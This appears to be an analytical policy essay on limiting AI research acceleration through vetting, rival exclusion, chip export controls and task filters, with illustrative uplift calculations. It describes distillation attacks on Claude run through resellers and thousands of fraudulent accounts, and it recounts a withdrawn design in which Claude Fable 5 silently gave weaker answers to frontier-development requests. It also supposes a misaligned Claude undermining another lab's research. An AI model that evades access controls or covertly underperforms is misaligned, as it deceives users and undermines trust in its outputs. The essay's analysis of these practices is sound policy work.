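The earlier example of 1,000 readers can also show how little vetting does against acceleration. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the readers hold 100 units of research capacity, 80 of them in a few frontier labs and 20 spread over everyone else. Suppose also that the acceleration hazard is proportional to the capacity of the readers who get the finding.

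The gatekeeper admits the labs and 90% of the rest. The admitted readers then hold 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 98 of the 100 units, so vetting reduces the acceleration hazard by 2%. A nearly identical gatekeeper cut the expected number of malicious readers by 95%.

Even 2% is probably too high, because it assumes that the people turned away have as much capacity as the average reader outside the labs. If they are mostly newcomers and volunteers with half that capacity, the gatekeeper has removed only one unit.

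The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 80. If the labs hold a share *s* of all capacity, and the gatekeeper admits the labs and a share *a* of everyone else, vetting removes (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*) of the hazard. If *a* is 0.9, vetting removes at most 10% of the hazard, even if the labs hold no capacity. A gatekeeper who admits most legitimate researchers therefore can't reduce acceleration by much.

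Excluding the labs and admitting everyone else would remove 80 units, but it would also remove the readers who could apply the finding to the strongest models. For the reward-tracing tool, that could eliminate most of the safety benefit. For the cheaper training technique, the loss would be smaller because its main use is to build more capable models. The discoverer might then question whether to share it at all.

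Proportionality is a rough assumption that probably understates the labs' part in moving the frontier, because hundreds of readers with a fraction of a unit each can't easily pool their compute for one large training run.

### How concentrated computing power is

Nobody has measured research capacity directly, but there are estimates for its most countable ingredient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor:

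| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at the time at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. By these estimates, the five labs had between 38% and 51% of the total, well short of the 80% in the example. Epoch AI judged that they probably had less than half.

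The comparison is imprecise on both sides. Much of the remaining computing power is used for jobs such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram, and its operators are unlikely to train a frontier model with it. The labs' figures also include the chips used to answer customers' questions, which made up roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

If the labs' true share were 45%, vetting would remove 5.5% of the hazard instead of 2%, which is still very little. The obvious alternative, excluding the labs, would remove only 45% instead of 80%, which makes the case for it much weaker.

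Computing power may be becoming more concentrated, however. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and that theirs grows a third faster than the world's. They would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at the present rate for that long without dramatic changes in the economy.

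By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use, so a gatekeeper who judged applicants by the chips they owned would miss two of the three largest users in the table.

### What if the leading labs already know?

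The best objection to worrying about frontier labs as readers is that they may already know the finding. A lab runs many experiments and publishes only some of the results, so it may have found the cheaper training technique a year ago and told nobody. If so, sending it the paper doesn't speed up its work, and a discoverer who withholds the paper to slow the lab down is mistaken.

The objection can be built into the example by writing a reader's uplift as

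uplift = (1 − chance of already knowing) × research capacity.

Commey's model of withholding has the same form. Suppose that the 80 units belong to a leader with 50 and a fast follower with 30, and that a small lab holds 5 of the other 20. With invented chances of already knowing, the uplifts are:

| Reader | Chance of already knowing | Research capacity | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9 | 50 | 5 |
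| Fast follower | 0.4 | 30 | 18 |
| Small lab | 0.1 | 5 | 4.5 |

The leader has ten times the small lab's capacity but gains hardly any more from the finding. The follower gains more than three times as much as either, because it has the capacity to use the technique and may well not have it yet. On these numbers, sharing the finding with the follower carries the greatest risk of acceleration.

Accepting the objection makes the whole hazard smaller. If everyone outside the two big labs resembles the small lab, their 20 units give a combined uplift of 18, and the total is 41, compared with 100 if nobody had known. The discoverer should take that seriously, because it more than halves her reason for keeping quiet. But vetting still does little, since turning away a tenth of the smaller readers removes 1.8 of the 41, or about 4%, and the follower still gets access.

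The follower ranks first only if the leader is very well informed. If the leader is less than 64% likely to know the finding already, its uplift exceeds 18 and it becomes the most dangerous reader.

Outsiders can't easily judge how often the leading labs already know about a finding. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid accelerating other developers. It apparently believes that at least some of them don't already have the information, though it also has commercial reasons to be careful.

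*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could find a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. The models had never seen that paper, which describes a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A lab can't yet rely on its models to rediscover such a technique, and a published finding can still add a lot. But the test covered only one technique, and the models worked without the human researchers that a lab also has, so we can't conclude from it whether 0.9 is a reasonable figure for a leader.

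A lab can also know of a technique without knowing whether it works. The right idea may be on a list of a hundred that the lab hasn't tried. A paper showing that this one works lets the lab try it first and skip the failed experiments. The formula should therefore use the leader's chance of having tested the technique, which is lower than its chance of having thought of it.

### Moving the frontier and closing the gap

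Adding up uplift across readers mixes two effects. Uplift to the leader makes the world's most capable model arrive sooner, while uplift to a follower narrows its gap with the leader but doesn't advance the frontier unless the follower overtakes.

Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on its index of general capability. At that rate, a follower 7 points behind the leader is six months behind. A finding worth 3.5 points to any lab that lacks it would move the frontier forward by three months if the leader got it. If the follower got it instead, the gap would shrink from six months to three, and the frontier wouldn't move.

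Someone who cares only about when the first dangerous system arrives should count the leader's uplift of 5 and mostly ignore the follower's 18. The follower's uplift still matters somewhat because it narrows the leader's lead. A leader six months ahead can stop for four months to test a worrying model and still be first, which it can't do with a three-month lead. The follower will also have its own dangerous system sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. On the other hand, many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would concentrate power, and a narrower gap makes it less likely that one company will hold all that power.

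The disagreement is over how harmful a unit of uplift to the follower is compared with a unit to the leader. If it is more than about 28% as harmful (5 divided by 18), the follower is still the reader to worry about most.

Estimates of how far followers lag vary a good deal. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. Google has been behind despite having plenty of computing power. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026), a DeepMind employee said that Google had neglected agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself, while it rushed to defend its search business.

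In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) judged that Google was far behind the frontier. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, although FutureSearch had given only a 10% chance of a release by a date five months later. The model entered the Artificial Analysis index in ninth place, and FutureSearch predicted that a Gemini model would first top the index around November 2027. This new prediction deserves wide error bars because FutureSearch missed the release date by so much. Ninth place is also a poor measure of Google's distance from its rivals, since one company can hold several places in the index.

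Public rankings leave out the models that labs keep for themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears more powerful than Mythos, and does not plan to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2's advantage on a general index is only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates the model, and he gives several plausible reasons for holding it back, including the worry that it would accelerate others. A follower that is close behind on general ability could thus be much further behind on the ability that matters most for acceleration.

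### Google's access through Project Glasswing

Google was an easy choice for Project Glasswing because it defends important software. But it is also a rival developer with great research capacity, which made it about the riskiest partner available for acceleration. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents some of its computing power from Google.

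Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, the company's most capable yet for coding and agentic tasks, and attributes its cybersecurity skill to that broader ability. A model that can understand and modify a complicated web browser can probably do the same with the software used to train AI models.

Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity uses of the model, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic used automated detectors to monitor for misuse, but they did not block the trusted defenders' requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would use the model for defensive security work and share what they learned.

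The agreements also contained confidentiality terms. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo said that the partners had asked for these at the outset, and that the company had since changed the agreements so that important information could be shared more widely, including outside the project. This sharing helps defence because a flaw in one company's software may also exist in another's. The revised terms would make little sense for a finding that one wanted to keep from rival developers.

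None of these accounts reports that Google used Mythos Preview for AI research, and a rule limiting the model's use to cybersecurity would have forbidden it. Google also had good reasons to comply, since it could have lost its access and a large customer for its chips by breaking such a rule.

Anthropic might not have noticed a breach. A request to make a training program run faster looks like ordinary software engineering, so a detector built to catch hackers might well miss it. Participants could also reach the model through cloud services, including Google's, which made Google a rival, a supplier and a customer at once.

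Even from permitted work, Google's staff would have learned how well a stronger model handles difficult code. That is an idea hazard, but probably a small one here, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of the model's abilities.

Any protection Glasswing gave against acceleration came from the restriction on use. The vetting selected a company with more computing power than any other, and that choice was correct by the vetting's own standard.

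### How much models speed up AI research

If a rival used a borrowed model for research, the harm would depend on how much the model sped up the rival's work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its own research, but that it did not believe the speed had doubled. Benzinga reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products.

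Anthropic expects serious trouble to begin around a threshold that SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The company said it was less confident than before that it remained below this level, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

Google reported a smaller effect. In October, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to the safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), although it was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems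 helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work on a new model without raising the overall pace, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Still, a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview, and neither statement shows how large the effect is.

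Outside checks have mostly shown how hard acceleration is to measure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February evidence. It objected that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to staff surveys like Anthropic's, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. When METR made its own assessment in October, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude.

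If anything, the uncertainty has grown since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same week, describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform better on some kinds of work than on others.

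If a rival borrows a model that makes research *r* times as fast, using it for *t* months adds roughly *t* × (*r* − 1) months of progress at the rival's unaided pace. With *r* at 1.5, which would fit Anthropic's description, six months of use adds about three months of progress.

A rival with good models of its own gains less from a borrowed one, for the same reason that a lab gains less from a finding it already has. If the rival's own models make its research 1.3 times as fast, six months with a borrowed model that makes it 1.5 times as fast adds 6 × (1.5 − 1.3), or 1.2 months of progress. If the borrowed model instead doubled the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, it would add 4.2 months, enough to close most of a six-month gap.

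## Shutting out rival developers by identity

A developer that doesn't want to give a rival those extra months can screen applicants by whether they are competitors, instead of whether they are legitimate, and turn competitors away. That test would have kept Google out of Project Glasswing.

The readers who matter most, those at rival frontier labs, are easy to identify because these labs are few and well known. AI companies already check for rivals, mostly for commercial reasons, so there is some record of how well exclusion works.

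### No-competition terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI similarly forbids using its models' output to develop competing models. An older version of its *Business Terms* lists some exceptions. For example, a shop could use the output to train a program that sorts customer complaints, as long as it didn't share the program, but it couldn't train a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

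Both companies let customers own the answers they receive, so their claim against a customer who trains a competing model is mainly for breach of contract. The damages may be small. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost profits and cap most other liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a rival that spent $1 million on Claude while building a competitor would owe at most $1 million, though a court might not enforce the cap for a deliberate breach. Losing access is the more serious penalty, and Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule against building competing models.

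### Two cut-offs in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, which sold a coding tool that ran on Claude and other models, after news reports that OpenAI was buying the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

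OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, another start-up called Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. In about six weeks, Windsurf had gone from customer to presumed rival and back, while some of the people who knew its technology best had moved to Google, an actual rival of Anthropic's.

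At the end of July, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this use "a direct violation of our terms of service" in a statement to WIRED, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces. OpenAI replied that it had used Claude for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected its internal tools to Claude to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety.

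Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, with good reason, since rivals are well placed to find faults in each other's models. But the exception meant that Anthropic had to judge why OpenAI was using Claude, which is harder than checking who the user is. Programming problems that OpenAI sends to Claude to compare it with GPT-5 could look exactly like problems it sends to collect training data.

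### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China before it broadened the ban in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule covers companies anywhere in the world that are controlled by owners in unsupported regions, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based there.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also wrote that these companies could use its models to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied firms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) described the aim as preventing a US adversary from advancing in AI. That is close to a worry about acceleration, but only in certain countries.

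Ownership is also a crude indicator of who could build a frontier model. A Chinese-owned furniture retailer in Singapore loses access even if it has never trained a model, while Google can keep its access even though it trains frontier models.

### Hidden reasoning

Labs also withhold from every customer the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer, because those steps are unusually good training material. A model can learn how to do a long calculation by training on the steps, but it learns little from the final answer alone.

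When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and wanting to keep the option of monitoring the unedited version. Google and Anthropic switched to summaries in 2025.

Hiding a model's reasoning avoids the problem of identifying rivals, but it also deprives outside safety researchers of some of the best evidence about why a model behaved badly. Rivals have also found partial substitutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but it is still a worked solution that a rival can train a model on.

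### Distillation through false accounts

That technique was part of a larger operation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
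| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

The labs bought access from resellers that spread requests across many accounts they controlled. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

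The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts about one narrow skill. It also found accounts that shared payment methods, and details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A lab can use such grades as rewards to train its own model to produce answers Claude would score highly. This form of distillation needs only Claude's scores, so hiding Claude's reasoning wouldn't prevent it.

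Anthropic identified the three labs largely from its own records, though it said industry partners had corroborated some of this. None of the labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access limits.

More accusations have followed. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of some 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation.

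According to the same summary, some labs bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to block than direct attacks. The customer who had the conversation may be honest and pass every check, and the lab that trains on the record never needs an account.

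### How much distillation matters

The US government takes the strongest view. In a joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called the practice the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

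Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They allege that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to build on. These errors make the advisory weaker evidence about what went into any particular model, though they don't refute the main accusation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

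Even a relatively small number of exchanges can be useful, because the later stages of training need far less data than the trillions of words used in the initial stage. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had made small models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be useful if they were good examples, and MiniMax's 13 million could supply a whole late stage of training even if MiniMax discarded most of them.

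ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a rough comparison. In 2023 its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models, and Stan writes that several smaller Chinese labs on Anthropic's list have since overtaken it. But ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons.

The best evidence comes from a case where distillation became harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who says that better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese lab Z.AI. If that is right, distillation was saving Z.AI time.

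Distillation mostly helps trailing labs catch up, because a lab can't copy a skill from a stronger model until someone builds that model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Blocking distillation therefore does more to preserve the leading lab's advantage than to slow progress at the frontier.

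### Staff who change employer

Researchers know their employers' findings, and they often go to work for competitors. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor.

The following month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired away staff to obtain trade secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

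Both cases involved specific secrets, and Li's also involved copied files. If the main idea of the cheaper training technique fits in a sentence, a researcher can take it to a new employer without copying anything. Trade-secret law also covers memorised secrets, but it is hard to prove that someone used one when the new employer might have had the same idea independently.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Britain allows more of them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff there not to work for rivals for up to a year. A year is a useful delay when followers are 6 to 12 months behind, but it is expensive, and staff can join a rival afterwards.

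### Limiting the reader's chips

Governments could instead limit the computing power a developer has to act on findings, while leaving it free to learn whatever it can. In the earlier example, the fast follower gained 18 units of uplift from a finding. Halving its research capacity would reduce this to 9. The limit would also reduce the uplift from every other finding, including those the follower reads in a journal, learns from a new employee or discovers for itself.

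For years, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, among other places. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt from this second requirement.

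The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the purpose was national security. It did not argue that AI in general should develop more slowly.

Enforcement still depends on knowing who the customer is, and intermediaries can obscure that here too. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. But a large training run needs thousands of chips in constant use for weeks or months, so it should be harder to hide than a few hundred messages from each of 24,000 accounts.

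The Business Times reports, again citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release is worth six months of progress at the frontier, one release a year would leave the company another six months behind each year. This probably overstates the effect, since a model that takes a year to build should be a bigger step than one that takes six months. Moonshot's forecast was also made only a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes a complete loss of access that may not happen.

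Chip scarcity also encourages labs to find more efficient methods. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model perform as well as models three or four times its size. If Z.AI publishes the design, American labs with far more chips can use it too.

### Safety or market position

Critics of these measures suspect that the companies are using safety as a pretext to protect their market share. They also see a risk of regulatory capture, in which government rules come to serve the industry instead of the public.

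The contracts give them some support. Anthropic's ban on building competing products applies equally to careless rivals and to those with better safeguards than Anthropic has, and Kaplan's explanation of the Windsurf decision was openly commercial. The February accusation also struck many people as hypocritical. AI companies have trained on vast amounts of writing without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is a legitimate technique that labs routinely use on their own models.

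Anthropic replies that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, and that foreign labs can pass the copied abilities to their armed forces. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) supports the military claim. It describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The claim about safeguards is plausible, but Anthropic offered it in February as a prediction, without test results for the three labs' models.

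The ban on Chinese-owned customers also cost Anthropic money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. The decision is hard to explain by short-term profit alone, though a company might accept such a loss to keep a competitor weak.

Anthropic's argument is strongest against misuse by particular governments and by people who obtain unprotected models. It is incomplete as an argument against acceleration, because American labs can speed up AI development at least as much as the labs Anthropic excludes. A policy meant to prevent acceleration would judge developers by their research capacity and safeguards, wherever they were based, and would also limit the company that wrote it.

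### What exclusion can stop

Exclusion works best against a rival that has to operate in the open. OpenAI's engineers could hardly have kept using Claude Code every day under false names, because hundreds of people might have known and American courts could have punished the company. A foreign lab willing to use resellers is harder to stop, but better defences can make the data it collects scarcer and more expensive. A reseller's account can pass an identity check, but a restriction on the task, such as the one Anthropic put on frontier model development with Claude Fable 5, would still apply.

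A finding is much harder to keep from rivals than a model is. Suppose the discoverer of the cheaper training technique shares it with 200 academics and excludes every frontier lab. If each academic independently has a 1% chance of joining a lab or telling someone there within a year, the chance that no lab hears of it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Excluding the labs probably delays them by some months, but the discoverer shouldn't count on a longer delay.

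If the discoverer is itself a frontier lab, excluding competitors does not slow that lab's own use of the technique. Its lead grows, but the exclusion does not require it to spend the extra time on testing.

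## Restricting the task instead of the person: Claude Fable 5

A reseller that loses one false account can open another, so a developer that wants to exclude rivals has to keep working out who its customers are. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a method that avoids this problem. It gave its new model, Claude Fable 5, a filter for requests to help build a frontier language model. Anyone who made such a request would get weaker help, whether they worked for OpenAI, a Chinese lab or a university.

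The filter outlived the summer, but Anthropic abandoned its original design within two days.

### What the filter covered

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Fable 5's launch announcement said that automatic classifiers would pass requests on three subjects (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. A fourth subject, frontier model development, appeared only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card.

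*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by a researcher outside the company, reproduces the original text of that section. It gave three examples of what the filter covered:

- pretraining pipelines, the software that collects, cleans and feeds in the text for a model's first and largest stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which splits one training run across many chips
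- the design of the chips themselves

Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman (2026) reported the same share of traffic in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The filter probably still affected organisations beyond its intended targets. If Anthropic had 100,000 organisations as customers, 0.1% would be 100, which is far more than the number of frontier labs and fast followers.

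The three examples are mostly engineering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the speed-up from AI in the company's own research was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The filter therefore covered the kind of work in which Fable 5 was likely to save a rival the most time.

In Section 1.5, Anthropic gave the same reason as in its February risk report, that it worried about accelerating developers without adequate safeguards. It again acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but such terms mostly restrain people who intend to follow them. Anthropic wrote that enforcing the rule with a filter "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

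The system card also cites the filter in assessing a risk unrelated to the speed of AI progress. If Claude had aims Anthropic never intended, it might undermine the research of another lab that was using it to build powerful models. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because the filter gives other frontier developers less reason to use Fable 5 for such work.

### The hidden version

In the original design, Fable 5 would answer a flagged request rather than refuse it or hand it to another model, but with adjustments that made it less effective at frontier development. The user would not be told. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic called apparent distress in the model. The company found no such increase in the version it launched.

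*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the filter. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, and Anthropic could launch it quickly with very few false alarms.

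The argument about probing is reasonable. Someone trying to get round a visible filter can tell whether each attempt worked, and can keep changing the request until it gets through. This is much harder when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. But the essay on silent safeguards asks why, if hiding a filter works so well, Anthropic didn't do it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the stakes seem higher.

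Honest users lose the same information. If a researcher follows Fable 5's advice and her training run goes badly, she can't tell whether she made a mistake, the model made one, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. These doubts affect anyone who works near the boundary, many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests.

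A hidden filter is also hard to correct. Users' complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier safeguards more precise, but users can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell if Anthropic widened the filter later.

One commenter on the essay argued that the secrecy would mostly fool ordinary people, because a well-funded Chinese lab would soon learn to recognise a weakened answer. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the full model's work could easily spot one. Anthropic withdrew the hidden version so quickly that we are unlikely to find out who was right.

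### The reversal

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage in the system card. Within hours of the launch, AI researchers and policy experts were attacking it, including safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but that the section on frontier development was the damaging part.

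Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the filter visible. It apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June it issued a revised system card with a new description of the filter. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers who reached the model through their own software got a refusal with a reason, and could set another model to take over.

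The next day, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 altogether when the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report about bypassing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it was unrelated to this filter. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic warned that with visible safeguards, users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's biology filter, which had been visible from the start, raised one on 10 June, when a reporter for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8.

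A reader of the essay soon reported an odd case in which the frontier filter triggered while Fable 5 was checking, and trying to fix, suspect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the reader would not have noticed without the message.

### How much the filter withholds

That reader's experience raises doubt about how much the filter can do. A flagged user still gets help from Opus 4.8, so the filter withholds only the additional help Fable 5 could have given.

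Fable 5 scores much higher on some tests than Opus 4.8, the model that replaced it for flagged users. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which uses tasks from real software projects, Anthropic reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Flagged users therefore got a model that scored less than half as high as Fable 5 but still higher than GPT-5.5.

Another of Anthropic's tests, which asks a model to make a small language model train faster, is closer to what the filter covers. Mythos 5 sped up training by about 70 times, Opus 4.8 by about 33 times, and the older Opus 4.7 by about 51 times. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, so a user who told it to keep going might recover some of the difference.

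Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 would make a rival's work 1.5 times as fast and Opus 4.8 would make it 1.35 times as fast. Over six months, a perfect filter would reduce the rival's progress by 6 × (1.5 − 1.35), or 0.9 months, and by less if the rival had its own model that was better than Opus 4.8.

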